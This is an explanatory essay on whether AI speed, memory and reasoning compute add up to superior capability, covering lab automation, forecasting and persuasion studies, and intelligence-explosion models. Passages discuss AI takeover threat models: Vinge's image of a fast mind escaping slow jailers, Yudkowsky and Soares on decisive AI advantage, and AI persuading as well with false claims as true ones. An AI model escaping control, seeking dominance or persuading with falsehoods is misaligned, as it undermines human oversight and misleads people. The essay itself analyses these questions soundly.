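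It is also unclear how much of the gain came from GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, when the team gave the model internet access, analysis tools and the paper describing the previous record, and the laboratory also began using better DNA and cell material. Buntz reports that Michael Jewett, whose group held the record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own. Before seeing Jewett's paper, however, the model had suggested replacing some expensive ingredients with cheaper precursors, a change central to Jewett's savings. Jewett's group had tested 1,231 mixtures, and the new project needed about 24 times as many tests to improve on the group's record. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers only one protein and one production system.

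In a smaller project with the company Red Queen Bio, GPT-5 tried to improve a standard way of joining pieces of DNA and putting them into bacteria. People carried out 44 variants of the joining step over five rounds, with each experiment taking one or two days. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that the researchers measured each variant only once. When they retested the best eight, many showed smaller gains than before. Gains usually shrink when a laboratory retests the best of many noisy results, because some of those results were high by chance. Further repeats confirmed a 79-fold improvement for the whole procedure, most of which came from concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA.

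A mistake in planning can spoil many parallel tests at once. In October 2026 Google and the chemistry company Molecule.one asked an AI system to find a useful new reaction. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reports that the system spent 30 minutes planning 384 experiments to remove a nitrogen atom from a molecule. Human chemists adjusted the plan, robots started work two days later, and the analysis was finished six days after that. Nearly every experiment failed because it contained the same two ingredients, which neither the AI nor the chemists had foreseen would be incompatible. One experiment without them worked. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that after replacing the problem ingredient, the system succeeded in 37 of 96 attempts and then in six of seven. A small trial batch might have revealed the problem with far fewer experiments, but it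 would have added another round.

The whole project still took only a month, and some laboratories are much faster. PoLARIS, a system from North Carolina State University and Brown University, makes tiny crystals inside moving droplets and measures how brightly they glow. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, it ran 120 experiments in 12 hours, using each result to adjust the next experiment. At that rate, the 20 tests in the halving example would take two hours, even if run one after another. Kelly's point about calendar time therefore matters far less for fast chemistry than for ageing or chronic disease.

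In other projects, ideas have accumulated faster than people could test them. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a system that generated 1,933 hypotheses about how 16 amino acids affect yeast, but tested only those about five of the amino acids. People still handled some of the physical work, according to The Brighter Side's *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn*. At Stanford, AI agents playing the members of a research group designed 92 small proteins, called nanobodies, to attach to new variants of the COVID virus. The agents did the main planning in an hour or two of discussion, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford researchers develop AI scientists for therapeutic discovery* (2026). In tests, human scientists found two that attached well to both the new variants and the original virus. John Pak, who worked on the project,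 said the agents didn't know what equipment the laboratory had, so people had to choose which suggestions to pursue.

### When a simulation can replace an experiment

A simulation can remove the wait for an experiment if scientists know the relevant laws, can measure the starting conditions and have enough computing power. Testing a computer program needs no laboratory, and computing power limits the pace of much machine-learning research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict the shapes of many proteins without a new experiment for each one, but it learned to do this from structures that laboratories had spent decades determining by experiment.

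Kelly accepted that computers would one day simulate cells much faster than real cells live, but argued that scientists would still have to check the simulation against real cells, at the speed of real cells. A reader of Kelly's essay replied that once a good digital model exists, experimenting on it is a form of thinking. This is true for questions like those scientists have already checked the model on. For a new kind of drug, or for ageing over decades, the model's accuracy is itself a hypothesis that only new observations can test.

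Even a real experiment can be a poor guide to the results of another. Of the six best mixtures in the protein project, the one that was cheapest per gram in test tubes had the lowest yield in the small wells that the robots used. It produced 3.04 grams per litre in the tubes but 0.29 in the wells. Smith and colleagues suspect that the wells let in less oxygen. A model trained only on results from the wells could have ranked that mixture last.

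In a chaotic system, small errors in the starting measurements grow rapidly. Amodei's example is three bodies moving under one another's gravity. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, and a million times more precisely by about 40. A faster computer doesn't help once measurement error limits the forecast. Averages can still be predictable when details aren't, which is why climate scientists can say that July will be warmer than January but not whether it will rain on a particular day in July.

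Cells are hard to simulate mainly because scientists haven't measured enough about them. Amodei, who once collected data on the proteins in cells, complains that these data often don't show which type of cell a protein came from, where in the cell it was, or what stage of its life the cell had reached. A modeller has to guess the missing values, and very different guesses may fit the existing data equally well. If two models based on different guesses predict different effects from a drug, more computing can find the dose at which their predictions differ most. Researchers must still give that dose to real cells and wait for the result to learn which model is right.

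## Whether speed and memory add up to better thinking, and how large the gap could be

Extra time and memory can often make up for weaker thinking, but the amount needed ranges from a few times as much to more than anyone could ever supply. The benefit of speed also depends on the task. A machine that thinks a million times faster than its opponent gains nothing at noughts and crosses, while a trader who is a few milliseconds faster than the others can take most of the profit.

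The precise question is whether a lesser mind, given enough time and memory, can do whatever a better one can. For each task, let *k* be the factor by which the lesser mind's time and memory would have to grow for it to match the better one. If *k* is 10, a faster computer closes the gap. If *k* is 10³⁰, the lesser mind could succeed in principle but never will in practice. If no *k* is large enough, the two minds differ in quality in the strictest sense. Bostrom's quality superintelligence doesn't require this, since he had in mind tasks that people can't do in practice.

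### Deutsch's view that people lack only speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, believes people can understand anything that has an explanation. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum discussion, quotes the main passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. The astronomer Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replied that if Rees meant speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If Rees meant something that no added hardware could supply, he was claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch regards that claim as an appeal to the supernatural.

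In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch divides the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argues that a brain can run any computable program, limited only by its speed and memory, and that anyone who builds a faster thinking machine has also found a technology that people could use to speed up their own thinking. Even a special brain part for mathematical insight would only exchange signals with the rest of the brain, so an artificial device could compute the same signals and replace it. On software, Deutsch thinks people already have the kind of program that can create any explanation. He guesses that every true AI will have it too, and so will have the same range as a person.

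Patel doubted that anyone can easily add speed and memory to a brain. He also asked whether everybody could work out quantum computing, given that more than a fifth of Americans score at the lowest level of a national literacy survey. Deutsch answered that, brain damage aside, these people lack software they could learn, just as someone who has never wanted to learn Mandarin can't speak it. Patel objected that identical twins raised apart have similar IQ scores, which suggests that people's hardware differs. Deutsch replied that some unmeasured similarity in how adults treat the twins might explain the similar scores.

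Even if Deutsch is right about the range of things people could eventually understand, his claim doesn't limit how far ahead a machine could be in the meantime. The brain extensions that would let people catch up don't exist.

### What a person with pencil and paper can do

In 1936 Alan Turing analysed how people calculate by following rules. They look at a symbol, keep track of their place in the procedure, write another symbol and move on. He argued that any computation breaks down into steps this simple. A patient person with unlimited paper could therefore carry out any program, including one that amounted to a superintelligence.

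Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion parameters for each token, which means about 64 billion multiplications and additions. A person who did one operation every ten seconds without resting would need about 20,000 years to produce a single token.

At the end, the person would have the token but might have no idea what the question was. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 with his "Chinese room", in which someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. A commenter in the forum discussion about Deutsch said that, with an endless notebook, they could work out a value of the Ackermann function too long for any physical notebook and still have nothing to say about it. On this view, understanding something means fitting it into a picture of the world and being able to rework it. Another commenter thought that any understanding would belong to the person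 and the notebook together. This commenter could have learned to manipulate logical symbols as a small child, but would not have known why anyone would want to, and could not have reconstructed the rules after forgetting them.

A third participant objected that Deutsch never equates computing with explaining. That seems true of his text, but it weakens his argument. Turing's analysis is a good reason to think that people can carry out every computation with pencil and paper, but if computing isn't the same as explaining, it gives less support to the claim that they can understand every explanation. That claim is a conjecture, and it is hard to test because people can't list the ideas they are unable to have.

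Deutsch quotes Einstein as saying that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. Writing helped Einstein remember and catch mistakes, but unlike the person in Searle's room, he took the important results back into his head, where he could reason with them. That works only for ideas that, once found, fit into a few chunks. A law of physics often does, but a proof that depends on thousands of separate cases may not, however long a person spends reading it.

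### Vinge's dog

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, asked in *Technological Singularity* (1993) whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. He used the example to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", which would exceed humans in more than speed. He thought too many people imagined only the weak kind, but he thought even that could be dangerous. He argued that a person whose jailers thought a million times more slowly would surely find a way out within a few years of the prisoner's own time.

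Nobody has run a dog's mind at high speed, so the example is an appeal to intuition. The intuition is strong, and Deutsch would probably share it. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone rewired it neuron by neuron, even though it has far less memory than a human brain. He also thinks an animal's program limits it much more than its speed or memory does. But he denies that there is a further step above the human mind, and the step from dog to human isn't evidence either way about that.

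Even a very stupid procedure can eventually solve problems that have a verifier. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a method that runs every possible program in turn, giving shorter ones more time, until one produces an answer that passes the check. This method is slower than the best program for the job by at most a fixed factor, but that factor doubles with every bit of the program's length. For a program of 125 characters, or 1,000 bits, the factor is about 10³⁰⁰. So *k* is finite for these problems but usually too large to be useful, for the same reason that brute-force search becomes impractical.

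Bostrom's idea of indirect reach offers a much shorter route: a mind that can't do a task builds something that can. People did this when they built computers to do arithmetic that nobody could finish by hand. A dog can't do it at any speed, so only minds that are already good enough to improve on themselves can have equal indirect reach. People who build a machine that solves a problem have the solution but may not understand it. If they are competing with the better mind, they also have to finish the machine before that mind acts.

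### Kasparov against the World

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, played a game over the internet against members of the public, who voted on each of their moves. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. They had 24 hours for each move, four young coaches to suggest moves, and chess programs to check the suggestions. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

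The 50,000 voters lost to Kasparov, but they gave him one of the hardest games of his life. The typical voter would have lost quickly and badly, so pooling their efforts raised the level of play enormously. Much of the improvement came from selecting good analysis. Irina Krush, a 15-year-old coach, organised analysis with strong players on a public forum, and the voters usually followed her advice. The crowd therefore played about as well as its best analysts could when many people checked their work. Kasparov also had the first move and could read the forum. We can't work out from one game under these conditions how many weaker players it takes to match a stronger one.

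### The measured exchange between training and use

Computer chess gives a rate at which extra thinking time improves play. Diogo Ferreira (2013) had the program Houdini play against itself at different search depths. Looking one half-move further ahead was worth about 66 rating points, enough to score 59% against the shallower version. If each extra half-move doubles the thinking time, a program rated 400 points below its opponent, and so scoring only 9% against it, needs about six more half-moves, or 64 times as much thinking time, to match it. Closing a 1,000-point gap would take about 33,000 times as much. The real figures would be higher, because the gain from each half-move shrinks as play improves and more games end in draws.

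Modern game programs combine a trained network, which evaluates positions, with a search that looks ahead. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from 2017, had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move its network rated highest and 5,185 when it also searched. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones measured how training and search can substitute for each other. He trained many programs to play Hex, in which two players place stones and try to connect opposite sides of a small board. A program with ten times as much training needed about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well. If that rate held across a thousandfold difference in training, the less trained program would need about 3,400 (15³) times as much search.

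Developers train a model once, but it searches every time somebody uses it. Suppose that training a model takes as much computing as a billion answers, and that Jones's rate applies. Cutting the training to a tenth saves computing equal to 900 million answers, but every answer then takes as much computing as 15 did before. The less trained model uses less computing overall only if it answers fewer than about 64 million questions. A company with many users should therefore train more, while somebody with a single very valuable question should use more computing on the answer.

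In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (2023), Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI compared several ways to replace training compute with compute at use. In games, searching ahead with roughly 40 times more compute could replace a roughly 40-fold increase in training compute. Generating many candidate answers could replace about a 1,000-fold increase when checking them took few resources, but this required a million times more compute per answer. When checking took many resources, it could replace only about a tenfold increase, using about 30 times more compute.

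Later work on language models found a similar pattern. Charlie Snell and colleagues (2024) gave a small model extra computing to work on mathematics problems and compared it with a model 14 times as large, keeping total computing equal. On problems the small model could sometimes solve without the extra computing, it could outperform the larger model. On the hardest problems, it was better to use the computing for more training.

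More reasoning also improved results outside mathematics. Metaculus, a website where people and programs predict future events, ran eight pairs of forecasting programs, each pair using the same model with more or less reasoning. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, the version that reasoned more won in all eight. GPT-5.1 with high reasoning averaged 11.3 points, compared with 4.6 at its standard setting and 6.5 for the newer GPT-5.2 at its standard setting, though the uncertainty ranges overlap. Adding more forecasters helped much less. A team of the best two programs did better than the best one alone, teams of up to about ten did similarly well, and larger teams did worse.

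Trading training for computation at answer time has limits. More attempts don't help if the model has no chance of success on any of them, or if nobody can pick out the right one. More reasoning can't replace a fact that the model never learned and can't look up. And in Jones's exchange, once a network plays well without search, further training can't reduce the search it needs.

### Tasks with little room at the top

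The notes for *Superintelligence 5* suggest imagining a curve for each task that shows how performance rises with speed, numbers or quality. Where the curve is flat, even a huge advantage makes little difference.

The limit on what better thinking can achieve is clearest in solved games. In 2007, after 18 years of work, Jonathan Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta announced that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. No amount of speed or intelligence can beat a player who makes none. Marion Tinsley, the best human player, came close to that standard, losing fewer than ten serious games in over four decades. Chess had far more room for improvement over the best humans. Computers drew level with them in the 1990s, kept improving, and now beat them almost every time. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the rules of the two games or from the skill of the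 human champions, who seemed nearly perfect in both.

Chaos also limits prediction, because a faster computer can't make up for errors in the starting measurements. Weather forecasts are no better than guesses beyond about 15 days, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. There is also little to gain at tasks people already do almost perfectly, such as adding up a short bill, although a machine may do them more cheaply.

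### Contests that the faster side wins

When the payoff depends on who acts first, a tiny speed advantage can win almost all of it. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim (2015) studied two investments that track the same index of American shares, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. When the price moves in one city, whoever trades first in the other makes a nearly certain profit. Between 2005 and 2011, the duration of a typical opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to seven, but the profit available from each one hardly changed. All the leading firms had become much faster, so the speed that won in 2005 was worthless by 2011, and a firm could still profit only by being faster than its rivals.

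Gwern points out that speed, accuracy and intelligence can substitute for one another when one system has to control or outwit another. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors without understanding its opponent, because it sees which shape the person is forming and makes the winning one just in time. His extreme example is a virus, which has no intelligence but can still win by multiplying too fast for its opponents.

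His example from the strategy game StarCraft offers a rough test of how much speed contributes. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar won ten games against two professionals. When DeepMind released the games the following month, critics noted that in battles AlphaStar could briefly give commands faster and more precisely than any person. DeepMind then limited how often it could act and how much of the map it could see at once. The later version no longer looked unbeatable, but it still ranked above 99.8% of active players, so strategy accounted for a good deal of its strength.

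Many contests lie between these extremes. In a lawsuit or a research race, a rival who is 1% faster gains little on any given day, but a large enough lead lets one side finish before the other can respond.

### Whether modest advantages are enough for dominance

In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that clear superiority on only one or two dimensions may give an AI a decisive advantage over people. They reason that small advantages compound, and that groups have often used modest leads in technology and planning to dominate others, as the Spanish conquistadors did with brains no different from those of the people they conquered. They also expect the AI's advantages to be large. They calculate that a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person even if imitating one signal from a neuron took a thousand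 transistor steps in a row. They present this figure as what physics allows, and it is far above the 8 to 120 times human speed that today's fastest large models reach.

A small advantage can compound over many rounds of a contest. If the rounds are independent and one side has a 55% chance of winning each, it will win the majority of 101 rounds about 84% of the time, and of 1,001 rounds about 99.9% of the time. But this assumes that the loser never learns, never copies the winner and can't change the game.

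The conquests are weaker evidence than they look. Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor in 1532 with 168 men, but smallpox had probably killed the previous emperor, and the empire was emerging from a civil war. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of local allies. Other Spanish expeditions with the same steel and horses ended in disaster. Only a handful of the several hundred men on a 1528 expedition to Florida survived. Counting only the better-remembered successes exaggerates how reliably a modest lead produces dominance. The cases do show that a small force can defeat an empire already weakened by disease and internal divisions.

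The economist Robin Hanson questions how one system could get so far ahead. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that "intelligence" is just a name for being good at many mental tasks, each of which draws on many separate skills, so no single improvement raises them all. In his analogy, someone in the year 1000 who had heard that industry was coming might have imagined it as a single object that a blacksmith could forge. Other people's software shares most of the advantages Bostrom lists, so Hanson compares a new AI with a world full of software rather than with an unaided person. One reader replied that big changes sometimes come from asking a new question rather than from better tools, as when the doctor Ignaz Semmelweis realised that unwashed hands were spreading disease.

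### Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about forecasting and persuasion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take nearly the opposite view to Yudkowsky and Soares. They consider superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, an incoherent idea. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this. Like Hanson, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which the AI alone is more intelligent.

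They also argued that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limits left machines so much room to do better. In other tasks, they said, much of the error comes from chance, and trained people already perform close to the best possible level. They made the testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, calls such predictions already falsified or soon to be, and uses the history of chess to suggest how the argument will fare.

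### The evidence on persuasion

The largest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). People rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and researched them in advance.

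| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The changes are relative to people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated. In the first two studies, no human persuader had an estimated effect above the AI's average. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

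The AI's lead seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, give or take about 1.7, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with how much people changed their minds, and accurate claims worked no better than false ones. This is close to a pure speed advantage, since the AI persuades about as well as a champion debater at the same pace and wins by saying more. However, the experiment changed length and delay together, so its results don't show which mattered more.

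In a separate study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

These effects mostly wore off. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which left the AI only 1.5 points ahead. The effect on giving had disappeared. All the conversations were written exchanges between strangers who had agreed to take part, on a platform that blocked pasted text. A friend, or an experienced negotiator speaking face to face, might do better than the debaters.

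The results are strong evidence against the general claim that trained people have reached the limit of persuasion, at least in text. They don't quite refute the specific prediction, because changing an opinion requires no sacrifice and giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very mild way to act against one's interests. Nobody in the experiment had an AI to help during the conversation, so the experiment also didn't test the pairing of person and AI that Narayanan and Kapoor consider the proper comparison.

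### The evidence on forecasting

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times reports that Jeffrey Liang built the winner alone in under 150 hours for about $2,000. The contest covers only four months, and its human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best.

Stricter comparisons show AI about level with the best people. In spring 2026, Metaculus compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best programs on 99 questions. The score is

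100 × ln( *p* / *q* )

where *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the programs and the professionals gave to what actually happened. The programs averaged −1.25, with a range of uncertainty from −4.9 to 2.4. This means that where the programs gave the true outcome 50%, the professionals typically gave it about 50.6%. A year earlier the average was −20, which corresponds to 61% against 50%. Nine of the ten professionals still beat every individual program.

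The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people chosen for their outstanding records in earlier tournaments. The superforecasters last made predictions for this test in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, though it plans to collect new predictions. This is still better evidence than the earlier claims that *AI forecasting in 2026* warns against. Those claims came from asking models about events that had already happened, so the answers could have been in what the models had read.

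Speed again seems to compensate for weaker judgement. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen writes that AI generally has worse judgement than people but can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's program read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He argues that people use their judgement partly because they don't have time to look everything up, and that a machine rarely has to take that shortcut. He also describes recent tournament results as more like exhibition matches than strict tests.

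The advantage may not extend to the questions that matter most for decisions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary questions, but about a year earlier it did significantly worse on conditional ones, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash. According to the article, experts thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

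Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting has held so far, because the programs have only drawn level. People and programs may both be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, or the programs may be passing the human level as they improve, as chess programs did in the 1990s. The first explanation becomes more likely if the programs' scores now level off for several seasons despite better models. If the scores keep rising, trained forecasters were further from the limit than Narayanan and Kapoor believed.

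## What these advantages imply for the speed of takeoff

If AI systems did all the work of AI research, progress would probably become several times faster. A fast takeoff would also require this progress to speed itself up further. Whether it would depends mainly on how much extra thinking helps when computing power stays the same, and on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. According to an estimate from September 2026, this feedback is currently too weak for a fast takeoff, but the shortfall is smaller than the uncertainty in the figures.

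### The speed explosion

The simplest argument for a fast takeoff relies only on speed. Sotala credits it to Ray Solomonoff (1985) and Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), among others. Suppose AI researchers who think at human speed need two years to design computers twice as fast, and then move onto those computers. The next doubling also takes them two years of thinking, but that is now one calendar year. The one after that takes six months, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … years, which adds up to four, so on paper the researchers are thinking infinitely fast after four years.

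The argument assumes that everything needed for a new generation speeds up along with the researchers. Chip design might, but building a factory and making the chips still take calendar time. If construction adds one year to each generation, the doublings take 3, 2, 1.5 and 1.25 years, approaching one year but never falling below it, so growth is still very fast but never becomes an explosion. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold speed-up, then take 14 years instead of four.

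The argument also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thinking. If each one took twice as much as the one before, the researchers' extra speed would only offset the extra thinking, and every doubling would take two years. If the amount more than doubled each time, progress would slow. Similar assumptions about difficulty determine the outcome in the models of software research.

### A model of software research

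A company can install a better program on chips it already owns, so software research doesn't have to wait for new chip factories. If AI systems improved their own software on a fixed stock of chips, and progress kept accelerating as a result, this would be a software intelligence explosion.

Economists built the standard model of research to explain growth in the whole economy. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, applies it to software with two equations:

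progress per year = *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(1 − β)

*R* = *L*^α × *C*^(1 − α)

Here *S* is the level of software, which doubles when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when some other improvement is equally useful. *R* is research effort, which combines researchers' thinking, *L*, with their computing power for experiments, *C*. The share α measures how much thinking matters compared with computing power. The exponent λ is the parallelization penalty, the loss in progress per researcher as more work at the same time. The number β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves, and *a* is a constant.

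Dividing progress by *S* gives the growth rate, *a* × *R*^λ × *S*^(−β). Once AI does all the research, better software means more thinking, so *L* rises in proportion to *S* while *C* stays fixed. The growth rate is then proportional to *S*^(λα − β). It rises as software improves if λα is greater than β, or equivalently if

*r* = λα / β > 1

If *r* is below one, progress still speeds up when AI takes over the research, but afterwards it slows down again.

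Forethought's middle estimates are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, which gives *r* = 1.2. With these numbers, each doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the one before, compared with 50% less in the speed explosion. If α, the weight of thinking, were one third instead of one half and the other estimates stayed the same, *r* would be 0.8 and progress would not accelerate.

### More researchers or faster ones

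The parallelization penalty is easiest to see by adding researchers all at once. With an exponent of 0.4, which is a harsh assumption, 50 times more researchers count as

50^0.4 = 4.8

times as much research effort. With Forethought's exponent of 0.6 they count as 10.5 times as much. Some of the new researchers have the same ideas as their colleagues. Others start work that a colleague's result, had it come a week earlier, would have shown to be pointless.

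Researchers who think 50 times faster don't lose effort in this way. Each one goes through the same steps in the same order and knows the result of each step before starting the next. In principle, they get as much thinking done as the original team would in 50 times as long, though they still have to wait for experiments.

Forethought considers a case in which an AI company replaces every researcher with 30 equally able AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for 900 times as much thinking in total. With computing power fixed and α at 0.5, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times faster and the extra speed makes it 5.5 times faster, for a combined speedup of about 15 times. The 30-fold increase in speed therefore has about twice the effect of the 30-fold increase in copies.

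The penalty also affects how a company should use its chips. In Erdil's ideal exchange of copies for speed, a provider can give up 125 copies to run one that is 25 times faster. At an exponent of 0.4, the 125 copies together do only as much work as 6.9 copies would without the penalty, so the fast copy does 3.6 times as much as they do. At 0.6 it does 1.4 times as much, and above two thirds the slow copies do more.

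### When computing power is the limit

In Forethought's equations, enough thinking can always make up for a shortage of computing power. This may be wrong, because researchers have to test ideas by training models, and thinking can't replace every test.

Economists describe how easily one input replaces another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. This is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Above one, the inputs are substitutes. Below one they are complements, which means that a shortage of either holds back the whole. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a formula that allows for any elasticity:

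*R* = (γ*C*^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ)*L*^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

where γ is the weight on computing. Suppose both weights are one half and the elasticity is also one half. If computing power stays at 1 and thinking rises from 1 to *L*, the formula becomes

*R* = 1 / (½ + ½/*L*)

This is Amdahl's law for a job when half of it can be sped up. With unlimited thinking, ½/*L* falls to zero, so research effort at most doubles. The table compares this case with two others. All three use equal weights and leave out the parallelization penalty.

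| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with 10 times the thinking | With 900 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 1.8 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 1 (Forethought's assumption) | 3.2 | 30 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 | no limit |

If the elasticity is below one, a software intelligence explosion is possible only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition fairly implausible, because if it held, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves.

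"Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?" estimates the elasticity of substitution between research labor and computing power, which measures how easily one can replace the other. It uses what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek spent on staff and computing between 2014 and 2024. In one version of the model, research needs raw computing power, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. In the other, research needs experiments close in size to the largest models of the time, and the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking without extra experiments would produce no extra progress.

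The estimates disagree because computing became much cheaper compared with researchers' wages, while experiments near the size of the largest models became more expensive because those models grew so fast. Over those years the companies spent a growing share of their research money on computing. Given the fall in the price of computing, this looks like a switch from people to machines, as it would be if the two were substitutes. But the companies also spent more on experiments even though each one had become more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with people.

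The data can't settle which version is right. There are 27 yearly observations, many of them partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024, that research always used a third as much computing as training, so the number of large experiments a company could run never changed in their data. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate for the same year in a 2026 paper, that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the result if the true ratio was constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

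A company could also avoid the shortage by experimenting on smaller models. How well this works depends on whether the results carry over to large ones. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works on GPT-3 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-2, so a laboratory with only small models might never have discovered the method's value.

### What AI researchers expected

The GPT-2 example comes from Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine an AI company with 30 copies of each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Computing power would keep growing at its usual rate, and the company would have enough additional computing power to run the copies.

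The researchers' estimates of how much faster AI progress would become ranged from 2 to 20 times. Most said the main constraint was the time experiments take to run, and one said that tasks were already queueing for chips. In the table, that range runs from the limit for complements to near the figure of 30 for an elasticity of one, so even people who do this work disagreed by almost the whole gap between the two cases.

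They saw ways to get more out of the same computing power. AI researchers could watch every experiment constantly, stop failing ones early, and catch subtle mistakes, including experiments designed to answer the wrong question. Small experiments would benefit most, because writing their code often takes longer than running it. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a finished model for a particular purpose, uses little computing power, so the company could do far more of it.

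The five interviewees disagreed about whether AI would choose better experiments. One thought people are already good at this and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could be. Another thought a few experiments produce most of the value, so a modest improvement in choosing them could matter a great deal. Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts and thinks they probably represent people who expect fast progress. They were guessing about a situation none had experienced.

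### Forethought's simulations

The most detailed case for a fast takeoff comes from Forethought, which ran its model many times using ranges for these uncertain numbers. The simulations begin when AI takes over all research at a company, and they hold computing power constant from then on. In them, this change makes software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a middle value of 8. Software had been doubling about every three months, so at the middle value the next doubling would take about 11 days.

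What happens afterwards depends on *r*. Forethought starts from Epoch AI's data on image recognition, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling in the number of researchers. It then makes a series of adjustments:

| Reason for the adjustment | *r* afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting value from image recognition | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also yields more capable AI, not just more copies | 2.8 |
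| Improvements after the main training phase | 4 |
| No growth in computing for experiments | 3 |
| No larger machines on which to discover new methods | 1.7 |
| Easy improvements run out before AI takes over | 1.2 |

Only the starting value of *r* comes directly from a measured trend in researchers and efficiency, and the adjustments to it rely heavily on judgement. For the effect of more capable AI, Forethought used a factor of 2, which lies between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With 1.7, the final value of *r* would be about 1.0, the threshold for acceleration. The simulations account for this uncertainty by drawing *r* from a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and progress accelerates at first in about 60% of them.

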